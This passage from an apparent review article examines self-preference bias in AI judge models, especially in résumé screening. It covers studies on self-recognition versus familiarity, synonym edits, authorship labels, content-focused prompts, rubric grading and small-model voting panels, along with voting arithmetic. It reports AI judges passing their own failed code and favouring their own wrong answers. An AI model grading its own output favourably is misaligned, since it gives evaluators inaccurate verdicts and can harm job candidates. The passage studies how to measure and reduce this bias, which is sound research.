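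Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both explanations on the same judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judges checked outputs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether code passes a certain test. The researchers measured how often a judge marked a failed output as passing, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

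On coding problems, nine judges with publicly available weights had a combined ratio of 1.88 for outputs they recognised as their own and 0.72 for their own outputs that they did not recognise, as the recognition explanation predicts. But a judge that believes code is correct may also be more likely to claim it as its own, so the difference does not establish whether the recognition or the favourable judgement came first. On a test of following instructions, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish.

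Familiarity did not fully explain self-preference either. If it did, the ratio should be about 1 among equally familiar outputs. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, it was 0.94 for instructions but 1.48 for code. The figure for instructions is weak evidence, because most judges had only a small bias on instructions to begin with. The estimates for the other quarters are too imprecise to be useful; one for code has a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 44.

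### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026) ran the kind of test that Panickssery and colleagues had suggested. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, they altered a judge's own text to make it harder to recognise. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a reason. The judge then saw the passage, the question and two such answers, one of them its own, and had to say which was correct.

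Because the correct option is known, self-preference counts as harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, and harmless when its own answer is correct. Mahbub and Feng dropped pairs in which both answers were right or both wrong, and verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

In the harmful cases, recognition and preference were again correlated, at 0.63 over almost 6,700 comparisons. Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's own reasoning with synonyms. Thirty human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. All five main judges picked their own wrong answers less often after the change, as did four more added as a check. For those four, the table shows how often each judge picked its own wrong answer in the harmful cases, and how often it correctly identified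 its own answer across all pairs.

| Judge | Picks own wrong answer | After two synonyms | Identifies own answer | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Harmful self-preference fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 4 to 9 per cent. It is striking that editing two words had any effect, but most of the harmful self-preference remained. The edit also affected harmless self-preference. DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy dropped by 2.8 points, although six of the nine judges became more accurate.

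The Mistral model's results are hard to explain by recognition. It identified its own answer only 8 per cent of the time, yet it picked its own wrong answer in 73 per cent of harmful cases, more than any of the other three models. Its harmful self-preference also fell the most, although its recognition barely changed. A smaller experiment with computer code gave similar evidence. When another model restyled the code without changing what it did, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in harmful cases against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 23 to 55 per cent, while its recognition stayed at about 14 per cent. Judging by the percentages, this experiment included a few dozen problems at most, so the result may be partly chance.

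Mahbub and Feng also checked whether the synonyms had made the answers worse in a way that the human raters missed. They had each judge assess the same kind of edit in pairs written by two other models. The edits changed verdicts much less in these pairs than in pairs that included the judge's own answer, and the researchers conclude that the edits worked mainly by reducing recognition. But a preference for familiar text would produce the same difference. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because some detection programs rely on the fact that such edits change a text's perplexity under a model more if that model wrote the text. Two synonyms would therefore make the judge's own answer less familiar to it, and would have less effect on how familiar it found other models' answers.

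### When both answers have the same style

Harmful self-preference and recognition both rose when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers read like the judge's work. If the judge recognises authorship by style, matching the styles should have reduced self-preference further. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once style no longer differed, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

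Neither explanation predicts this rise if the explanations concern only wording. Both could account for it if extended to opinions, since a judge might recognise its own opinion or find it more predictable than its rival's. But a judge may also pick the wrong option because it misread the passage, so the harmful cases on QuALITY mix self-preference with the ordinary confusion that Roytburg and colleagues control for. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, since a model that disagrees with an answer may not restate it well.

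Mahbub and Feng had the models write reasons for each other's choices to compare the influence of style and opinion. The judge then chose between its own wrong option, explained by the rival, and the rival's correct option, explained by the judge. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct option, so their own wording could make them less likely to choose their own answer. This result is consistent with both recognition and familiarity.

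Chen and colleagues had more success with a uniform style. They had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in an attractive style, and the DBG score, which compares a judge with outside judges, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Mahbub and Feng, by contrast, left the judge's own answer unchanged. The tasks also differed: Chen and colleagues used open-ended requests, which give a judge fewer occasions to defend a wrong belief. They also found that training two models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Such training would make each model's text more familiar to the other, but also make authorship harder to recognise.

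### Telling the judge who wrote what

Rewording a text changes both recognition and familiarity, but labels can change which source a judge attributes it to without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly preferred the summary labelled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail, the preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Labels made almost no difference to Llama 2 on either dataset.

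*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes a more controlled version with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model selected 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the models then graded the selections on a seven-point scale. They wrote no text of their own, so style could not reveal who had made a selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored on average 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

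Familiarity cannot explain a change in score when only the label changes, so the experiment is strong evidence that a belief about authorship can raise a grade. It is weaker evidence that familiarity does not cause ordinary self-preference. The researchers argue that each model's selections should have been the most familiar to it because they followed a characteristic pattern. But the researchers did not measure perplexity, and the models had not written the sentences.

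Showing judges the models' names does not always increase self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, but revealing which model had written each answer reduced that bias by about 8 per cent. If the judges had already recognised their own answers, the names would have added no information and the bias should have stayed the same, so prior recognition does not explain the decrease.

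The label experiments support the claim that a judge can prefer a text because it identifies the text as its own. They don't show that judges identify authors without labels, and the résumé judges had no labels. None of these experiments shows how much of the résumé judges' preference comes from recognition and how much from familiarity.

### What each explanation predicts for the countermeasures

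If judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, an instruction to ignore authorship gives them something specific to disregard. The instruction should help most with judges that recognise their own text well, and it should not change verdicts when the judge wrote neither text.

If familiarity causes self-preference, the judge is not using authorship, so telling it to ignore authorship should do little. Telling it to assess only quality may not help either, because it can score predictable wording as clear writing, which is part of quality.

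The content-focused instruction has two parts, which could work in different ways. The request to judge only the content might lead a judge to give less weight to phrasing, which would also reduce a preference for familiar text. A smaller preference gap would then not prove that recognition had caused the gap. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing each part of the instruction alone, or by adding pairs in which the judge wrote neither text. If the instruction also changed verdicts on those pairs, it would be affecting more than self-recognition.

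If self-preference comes from recognising authorship, votes from other models should help more than if it comes from liking familiar text. A voter that wrote neither text has nothing of its own to recognise, unless it mistakes a related model's writing for its own. Small models should then be especially safe voters, since weaker models tend to be poor at recognising even their own text.

Under the familiarity explanation, a voter can be biased towards text it did not write, because the bias depends on how predictable each text is to that voter. The same wording may be predictable to models with similar training. Small models can also have this bias, since Vicuna-7b, with 7 billion parameters, was one of the judges that favoured low perplexity more than people did. An evaluator would therefore have to choose voters to whom the judge's text is no more familiar than its rival's. Wataoka and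 colleagues suggest giving a model's verdict less weight on texts that have low perplexity for it, but they did not test this. For résumés, an evaluator could start by measuring how familiar the human-written and machine-written summaries are to each voter.

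## Telling the judge to attend to content

An employer can add a content-focused instruction to a screening prompt in a minute. Xu and colleagues tested one on GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, using the same pairs of human-written and machine-written summaries as before.

### The instruction and its effect

The original prompt lists relevance, skills and experience as criteria and does not mention authorship. The revised prompt tells the judge not to "consider or infer whether the resumes were written by a human or by AI", and adds: "Focus only on the quality of the content." Xu and colleagues give these words as an example and do not print the whole revised prompt, so it is unclear whether it kept the three original criteria.

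The instruction prohibits the judge from considering whether a human or an AI wrote a summary, but the self-recognition explanation is that judges favor text they recognize as their own. When GPT-4o compares its own summary with one by DeepSeek-V3, both are AI text, so the instruction would give it nothing to disregard. Xu and colleagues report the instruction's effect only for comparisons with human summaries.

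| Judge | Gap before | Gap after | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Own summary picked in 100 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 21 | 26% | from 91 to about 81 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 49 | 62% | from about 90 to 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% | from 86 to 80 |

These are again the gaps at equal measured quality, and the last column shows how often each judge would pick its own summary. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would pick their own in about four of every five matched pairs.

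Xu and colleagues give no margins of error for the gaps after the instruction. The standard errors of their original regressions imply a 95 per cent range of about 73 to 84 per cent for LLaMA's starting gap, so chance cannot explain its fall to 30 per cent. The range for DeepSeek-V3 is about 66 to 77 per cent, so its fall to 60 per cent is probably real, but the true effect could be much smaller than 12 points.

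They also do not report how often each judge picked its own summary before adjusting for style. The regression must be refitted to each new set of verdicts, and it may then give sentence length or tone a different weight. Part of the fall in the gap could therefore come from the regression attributing more of the judge's choices to style. The raw percentages would show how many verdicts the instruction changed.

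### Why the models may have responded differently

Xu and colleagues do not explain why the instruction worked so much better on LLaMA than on the other two judges. Any explanation is conjecture, because three models are too few to test it.

LLaMA may have recognised its own text more often, and so had more to disregard. The résumé study did not measure recognition, and the little evidence from elsewhere suggests the opposite. In Mahbub and Feng's code experiment, LLaMA 3.3-70B identified its own answer only about 14 per cent of the time. But code is very different from a résumé summary, and a model might recognise its own output in one and not the other.

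The judges may also have differed in why they preferred their own summaries. When the models only polished the human summaries, GPT-4o's gap shrank far more than LLaMA's. GPT-4o's preference therefore seems to depend more on the choice of facts, and LLaMA's more on wording. An instruction to focus on content would then correct more of LLaMA's preference. But DeepSeek-V3's gap also changed little when it only polished the human summaries, and it responded least to the instruction.

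A third possibility is that the models differ in how closely they follow a system prompt. Researchers could test this by telling each judge to ignore something unrelated, such as the candidate's hobbies, and measuring how much its verdicts change.

### A smaller gap without better judgement

Xu and colleagues take the reductions as evidence that an explicit prompt can partly disrupt self-recognition. But nobody had told the judges who wrote the summaries, so the instruction may forbid an inference about authorship that they were not making. A judge that favors "results-driven professional" as good writing could follow the instruction completely and still make the same choice.

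It is also unclear which summary a judge attending only to content should prefer. The judges saw only the summaries, and the machine-written ones often include facts from the rest of the résumé that the human ones leave out. A judge that paid more attention to content might therefore choose the machine-written summary more often. The regression adjusts for some of this difference, but a smaller gap does not by itself show that the judge is paying more attention to content.

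The instruction could also work by raising the possibility that an AI wrote either résumé, which the original prompt doesn't hint at. A judge might then mark down whichever summary looks machine-written, despite the order to ignore authorship. This too is conjecture, but such a penalty would reduce the gap even if the judge became no better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries, each with one it wrote and one a human wrote. Experienced recruiters prefer the judge's summary in 70 pairs and the human one in 30. Without the instruction, the judge picks its own summary in 90 pairs and the human one in 10, and the recruiters also prefer the human one in those 10. The judge and the recruiters therefore agree on 80 pairs, and the gap is 0.80.

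With the instruction, the judge picks the human summary in 25 more pairs, which lowers the gap to 0.30 whichever pairs those are. If the 25 include all 20 of the better human summaries that it had passed over, it now agrees with the recruiters on 95 pairs. If they are a random selection from the 90 pairs in which it used to pick its own summary, agreement falls to about 66.

Xu and colleagues had human verdicts on 30 pairs for each of the three judges, but they do not report how often each judge agreed with the raters before and after the instruction. With so few pairs, that comparison would reveal only a large change.

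### Control prompts

Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing one part of the prompt at a time. The table lists four changes to the original prompt and, for each, the most likely explanation if the gap narrows.

| Change to the original prompt | Likeliest reason for a smaller gap |
|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "Read both résumés to the end before you answer" | Almost any change of wording alters some verdicts |
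| Add only the request to focus on the quality of the content | The request works without any mention of authorship |
| Add "An AI may have written one of these résumés", with no prohibition | The mention of AI pushes the judge towards human text |
| Add the prohibition, but with "by you or by someone else" in place of "by a human or by AI" | The judge had been responding to signs of its own authorship |

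The irrelevant sentence is the baseline for the other three. If it reduces GPT-4o's gap by 10 points, only the reduction beyond 10 points can be attributed to mentioning content or authorship.

A full test also needs pairs with a known answer. Researchers could take two human summaries of similar quality and damage one, for example by adding a claim that contradicts the rest of the résumé. An instruction that improves judgement should help the judge choose the undamaged summary. Researchers could also damage the human summary in some of the mixed pairs. If the instruction had only biased the judge against AI text, the judge would then start choosing damaged human summaries over sound machine-written ones.

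### A reminder that corrected no biased verdicts

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt that reminds the judge of self-preference bias. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three outside models, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voted on which summary was better. A verdict counted as biased if the judge chose its own summary and most of the outside models chose the other one.

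The reminder corrected none of the biased verdicts. Further training on examples of biased and sound verdicts corrected 49 per cent. The paper's own method, steering, adds a fixed set of values to the model's internal activations as the model runs. Most versions of steering corrected 97 per cent.

Steering also reversed many correct verdicts. One version corrected 97 per cent of the biased verdicts but reversed 93 per cent of those in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary. The judge had largely stopped choosing its own summaries, good or bad, so steering would have looked very successful if measured only by how often the judge picked its own text.

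The reminder's effect on correct verdicts is unclear. By the definition in the results table, it reversed 88 per cent of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's summary, and every verdict in which it had rightly chosen its own. That would leave the judge wrong about nearly everything, so it seems more likely that these two figures count the verdicts that stayed the same, in which case the reminder had almost no effect. Barzdukas and colleagues do not discuss the figures.

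This reminder's failure is compatible with LLaMA 3.3-70B's large improvement in the résumé study. The judge here was a much smaller model, and it was warned about bias, whereas the résumé judges were asked to focus on content. Barzdukas and colleagues also discarded pairs whose verdict changed when the summaries swapped places, which would have removed many close calls. An instruction that affected only close calls could therefore reduce the résumé gap but correct nothing here.

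### Choosing on five criteria

An evaluator can also direct a judge's attention by listing what it should assess. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested a prompt that divides quality into relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They first had to find answers of equal quality, which they did without human graders:

1. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions from AlpacaEval, which produced 2,000 answers.
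2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on the five criteria. The researchers averaged all the scores for an answer.
3. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25 points, the smallest step on the scale. For example, two answers on how to clean a showerhead both recommended a bag of vinegar, and scored 9.25 and 9.375.
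4. Each model compared its own answer with the equal answers of other models, once in each order. Its own answer won only if the model picked it both times.
5. Each model also compared equal answers by two other models in the same way. One of the two was the target, and the researchers recorded how often the target won in both orders.

The bias is the win rate from step 4 minus the win rate from step 5. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs and the target answer in 43.4 per cent, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3 per cent and the target answer in 42.2 per cent, a bias of −0.229. Eight of the twenty models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had almost no bias.

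LLaMA 3.3-70B had a bias of −0.151, so it tended to prefer other models' answers to its own. In the résumé study, it strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones. The tasks differ, but together the results suggest that LLaMA favors machine-written prose in general more than its own. The résumé instruction specifically mentions human and AI text, which might be one reason it worked best on LLaMA.

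This measure also has weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the difference that Yang and colleagues allow between answers they count as equal. As a check, three experts sorted 1,000 closely matched answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 per cent of pairs, so in some of the "equal" pairs one answer is probably better than the other.

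Subtracting the baseline cannot remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues claim it does. As they define it, the baseline includes every pair twice, with each answer as the target in turn, so a consistent verdict always adds one win and one loss. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge prefers. If a judge prefers long answers and writes the longest ones, this method will still report self-preference.

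The subtraction does correct for judges that are sensitive to order. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two small models that Xu and colleagues add as voters, picked its own answer in 0.7 per cent of pairs and the target answer in 0.7 per cent, so its bias is about zero. Both figures are low because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders. It also did little better than chance when one answer was much better than the other, choosing correctly in 51 of 100 pairs.

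To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues changed the prompt. The ordinary prompt tells the judge to choose the higher-quality answer and reply with one letter. The structured prompt tells it to choose A or B on each of the five criteria before making a final decision. The reasoning is that a familiar feature, such as a style of formatting, can affect a judge's overall impression but should have less effect on its decision about a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

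The researchers describe the final verdict as a majority vote over the five choices, but their appendix prompt instructs the judge to base its final decision on overall quality and to output only one letter. The judge never writes down its five choices, so nobody can count them or check that it made them. In practice, the method is a longer content-focused instruction. The prompt also includes the claim that the approach reduces cognitive bias, so it combines a list of criteria with a reminder to be objective.

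Yang and colleagues tested the structured prompt on the four models with the largest positive bias. They also tried prompting the judge to explain its reasoning before giving its verdict.

| Judge | Bias, ordinary prompt | Bias, reasoning first | Bias, five criteria | Relative reduction, five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 8.8% |
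| Gemma-3-12B | 0.181 | 0.155 | 0.133 | 26.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 21.1% |

The headline average reduction of 31.5 per cent is the mean of the four percentages in the last column, so it covers only four of the twenty models. It depends heavily on LongCat-Flash-Chat, without which the average is about 19 per cent.

The smaller reductions may be partly noise. Yang and colleagues put the typical standard error of a bias score at about 0.022, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by 0.020. They call the reduction statistically significant for all four models but do not report the tests. A reduction that small could still be significant because the judges saw the same pairs under both prompts. As in the résumé study, a DeepSeek model responded least and one other model responded far more than the rest.

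The test doesn't show whether the prompt improves judgement or just makes judges pick their own answers less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be a useful test case, because it already picks its own answers too rarely. Its bias should rise towards zero if the prompt improves judgement, but would become more negative if the prompt only steers judges away from their own answers. Yang and colleagues did not try the prompt on any model with a negative bias. They report that the four judges still identified clearly better answers about as well as before, but give no figures.

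### Grading against yes-or-no criteria

In rubric grading, the judge decides whether a text meets each of a set of specific requirements, which gives it less freedom than a list of broad criteria. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on requirements that a program could also check, so the researchers knew the right answer in every case. Some requirements came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as to write without commas. Others were the 5,685 tests that accompany 177 programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

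Even these objective requirements did not eliminate the bias. An unbiased judge has a self-preference ratio of 1. On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, though usually only slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found the bias statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78 and GPT-5 at 20.15.

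GPT-5's ratio looks alarming partly because 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. If it wrongly passed 2 per cent of other models' failures and 40 per cent of its own, the ratio would be 20, even though it made few mistakes overall. Some of its wrong passes may also come from misunderstanding the problem, both when it wrote the code and when it graded it, rather than from self-preference. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains when they control for task difficulty, but GPT-5 can still misunderstand a task that most models find easy.

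Pombal and colleagues also ran the judges with publicly available weights on IFEval in several formats. Self-preference was significantly stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked requirements. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge identifies its own output more easily when it sees another beside it. The type of decision may also matter, since a slight preference can settle a comparison between two similar texts, but turning a clear failure into a pass takes a stronger one.

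Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they checked one requirement at a time than when they checked the whole list at once, although the reasoning behind the five-criteria prompt implies that narrower questions should reduce it. Asking judges to estimate the share of requirements that an output met produced about as much self-preference as checking each one. The advantage of these methods over pairwise comparison may therefore come mainly from grading each text separately.

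Many qualities evaluators care about have no objective test. Pombal and colleagues studied these with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written requirements, some about facts and some about qualities such as tone. They used the majority verdict of five large models as the standard. Self-preference changed a model's score by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, so the bias again varied in direction.

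Requirements about communication and about when to refer a patient to emergency care produced more self-preference than those about accuracy. Requirements that describe a fault, where a text loses points if the judge finds it, also produced more self-preference than those that describe a merit. The twelve judges include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than any of the résumé judges, but none from 2026.

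Pombal and colleagues' results suggest how an employer might write a rubric for résumés, though their study did not cover hiring. "Has at least three years of sales experience" should be safer than "communicates professionally", because the résumé's wording has less influence on the answer. The employer should apply such a requirement to the whole résumé, since two summaries of the same career may mention different facts.

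## Adding votes from smaller models

An employer can also leave the judge's prompt unchanged and add other models that can outvote the judge. Xu and colleagues put each of their three large judges on a panel with two small models, LLaMA 3.2-1B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. The three models on each panel compare the same two summaries, and the panel picks the summary with at least two votes.

They chose these two models because both had shown little self-preference, which they link to weak self-recognition. But the small models wrote neither summary, so they have no text of their own to recognise.

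| Judge | Gap, judge alone | Gap, panel | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Judge's summary picked by the panel in 100 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 30% | 52 | 63% | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 23% | 56 | 71% | about 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 29% | 43 | 60% | about 65 |

Voting narrowed the gap more than the instruction did for all three judges, and the reductions varied less between judges. Voting cut DeepSeek-V3's gap by 60 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the instruction. A panel can override some of the judge's verdicts without changing how the judge grades, so it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

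Xu and colleagues again give no margins of error and report results only for comparisons with human summaries. They also do not report a shortlisting simulation with the panel.

### The arithmetic of three votes

Suppose that the three models vote independently. Score each vote +1 if it goes to the judge's summary and −1 if it goes to the human one. A voter's preference gap is then its average score. GPT-4o, with 91 votes for its own summary and 9 against, averages 0.82. If the three scores on a pair are x, y and z, the panel's verdict is

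verdict = (x + y + z − xyz)/2

If all three vote for the judge's summary, the verdict is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If two vote for it and one against, the sum is 1 and the product is −1, so the verdict is (1 + 1)/2, which is also 1. Reversing every vote in either case gives −1.

For independent votes, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. If the voters' gaps are a, b and c, then

panel gap = (a + b + c − abc)/2

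If the two small models each vote by coin toss, b and c are zero and the panel's gap is a/2, so GPT-4o's 0.82 becomes 0.41. In 100 matched pairs, the small models will on average both pick GPT-4o's summary in 25 and both pick the human summary in another 25, so GPT-4o's vote makes no difference in those 50. In the other 50, the small models split and GPT-4o's vote decides the result. It picks its own summary in about 45 or 46 of these, so the panel picks GPT-4o's summary in 70 or 71 of the 100 pairs.

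Taking a majority vote between a judge and two coin tosses halves the judge's gap, whatever causes it. An employer could get the same reduction without small models by replacing a random half of the judge's verdicts with coin tosses. Adding four coin tosses to the vote instead of two would cut the gap from 0.82 to 0.31, and adding more would bring it closer to zero.

Two fair experts would also halve the gap. The reported gaps are for summaries of equal measured quality, and a fair expert has no reason to favour either one, so the expert's gap is zero, the same as a coin's. Experts would do better than coins only when one summary is better than the other.

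### How close the small models come to coins

Xu and colleagues ran regressions on each model's verdicts, which give some idea of how the small models vote. On their own summaries, LLaMA 3.2-1B had no significant preference (coefficient −0.028, standard error 0.030) and LLaMA 3.2-3B had a gap of 12 per cent.

The pseudo-R² of a regression measures how much better it predicts the verdicts than a coin would:

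pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression)/(log-likelihood of a coin)

The regression's measure of fit is 0 if authorship and style don't help predict which summary a model will pick, and 1 if they predict every verdict. It is 0.005 for LLaMA 3.2-1B, 0.059 for LLaMA 3.2-3B and 0.915 for GPT-4o. The published log-likelihoods can also be converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the regression gave to the summary the model picked, which would be 0.5 for a coin flip. That probability is 0.502 for the 1B model, 0.521 for the 3B model and 0.943 for GPT-4o.

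A model can have a low pseudo-R² without picking at random. A careful reader who chose summaries for reasons the regression leaves out, such as whether the claims are believable, would be just as hard to predict. The 3B model seems unlikely to be such a reader, since Yang and colleagues found that it picked the clearly better of two answers only 51% of the time.

The 3B model's choices also look further from chance before the adjustment for style. Xu and colleagues report a raw gap of at least 26 per cent for every model except the 1B, so the 3B model must have picked its own summary in at least 63 of 100 pairs.

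All these figures describe the small models' votes on their own summaries. On the panel, they voted on summaries by GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, but Xu and colleagues do not report those votes. The 3B model might favor GPT-4o's polished prose more or less than its own.

A model that always answers "A" has the same effect as a coin flip if the order of the two summaries is random, because its vote goes to the judge's summary half the time, whatever the summaries contain. Small judges tend to favor one position. *Reliability without Validity* compares judges by how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half.

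In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), this departure is 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and small and low-cost models generally have the largest departures. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B have the strongest preferences for the first slot. Both are larger than the small voters on the résumé panel. When Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.2-3B itself, it almost never chose the same answer in both orders. Random choice would do so half the time, so the model seems to have answered mostly by position.

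### Why the reported gaps are below the coin prediction

The next table compares the reported gaps with two predictions from the formula. One assumes the small models vote at random, and the other uses the gaps they had on their own summaries, −1 and 12 per cent.

| Large judge on the panel | Predicted with two coins | Predicted with the small models' own gaps | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 46% | 30% |
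| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 40% | 45% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36% | 41% | 29% |

The reported gaps are 7 to 22 points lower than the predictions, possibly because the small models lean slightly towards human text. If each small model picked the human summary in 55 of 100 matched pairs, the formula would give GPT-4o's panel a gap of 30 per cent. To match the reported gaps for the LLaMA and DeepSeek panels, the number would have to be 58 and 53 respectively. In the experiment with polished summaries, the 1B model favoured the human originals over its own revisions by 6 per cent, which hints at such a leaning, but the 3B model slightly favoured its own revisions.

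The regression could also account for part of the difference. Two coins halve the raw gap exactly, but the reported gaps come from a regression on the panel's verdicts. In that regression, the chance of picking a summary can approach 100 per cent if the summary has the right features. With two coins on the panel, the chance can never exceed 75 per cent, even when the large judge is certain to pick it. The regression therefore fits the panel's verdicts poorly, and its estimate could fall on either side of 41 per cent. The raw gaps would avoid this problem, but Xu and colleagues do not report them for the panels. GPT-4o alone had a raw gap above 92 per cent, so with two coins the raw gap should be above 46 per cent.

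Finally, the two small models may not vote independently, since they belong to the same generation of the same family. Whenever they agree, the large judge's vote cannot change the result. If neither small model favours either kind of text, the panel's gap is therefore the judge's gap multiplied by the share of pairs on which the small models disagree. Two models voting at random would disagree on half the pairs. If the small models disagreed on only 37 of 100 pairs, GPT-4o's panel would have a gap of 0.82 × 0.37, or about 30 per cent. Position bias could easily produce that much agreement. In the extreme case, if both small models always answered "A", the panel would too, and its gap would be zero.

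All three explanations could be true at once. Counts of how each small model voted, and of how often the two agreed, would show how much each explanation contributes.

### What random votes cost

The formula also works for accuracy. If a vote scores +1 for the better summary and −1 for the worse one, a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time has an average score of 0.60. Adding two coins halves that to 0.30, so the panel is right 65 per cent of the time. The coins override the judge on a quarter of all pairs, at the same rate whether the judge is right or wrong.

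Voters that do better than chance can also make a panel worse than its best member. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. Their average scores are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.20, so the panel's average score is (1.20 − 0.032)/2 = 0.584. The panel is therefore right about 79 per cent of the time, 11 points less than the stronger judge alone. It would beat that judge only if the two weaker judges were each right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the stronger judge were right 80 per cent of the time, the other two would each have to be right more than 67 per cent of the time.

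A panel with coins can look better than one with good voters if the preference gap is the only measure. The judge in the earlier example picks its own summary in 90 of 100 pairs, including all 70 in which recruiters prefer it. The table compares adding two coins to this judge with adding two capable voters, who are each right on 80 per cent of both kinds of pair and make their mistakes independently.

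| Who decides | Judge's summary picked | Gap | Agreement with the recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Judge and two coins | 70 | 0.40 | 65 |
| Judge and two capable voters | about 75 | 0.50 | about 90 |
| Recruiters | 70 | 0.40 | 100 |

The panel with coin-flip votes picks the judge's summary exactly as often as the recruiters do, but it picks the wrong summary in 35 pairs. The panel with capable voters differs more from the recruiters in how often it picks the judge's summary, but it is wrong in only about 10 pairs.

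Xu and colleagues do not report how often their panels agreed with the human raters. Their design also misses part of the harm from random votes, because both summaries in a pair describe the same candidate, so a random verdict can favor the worse summary without rejecting a better candidate. An employer usually compares different people, and two smaller models voting at random would override a quarter of the large judge's verdicts about who is better qualified.

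### Weighting votes by accuracy

An employer who knows how accurate the voters are can avoid this loss by giving better voters more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that equal votes are the best rule if all the voters are equally accurate and make their errors independently. For voters of unequal accuracy, the best weight for one that is right with probability p is

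w = ln(p/(1 − p))

The rule treats each vote as evidence. Suppose the 90 per cent judge picks summary A and the two 60 per cent judges pick summary B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If the two summaries were equally likely to be better before the votes, A is now four times as likely as B to be better, but a majority vote picks B.

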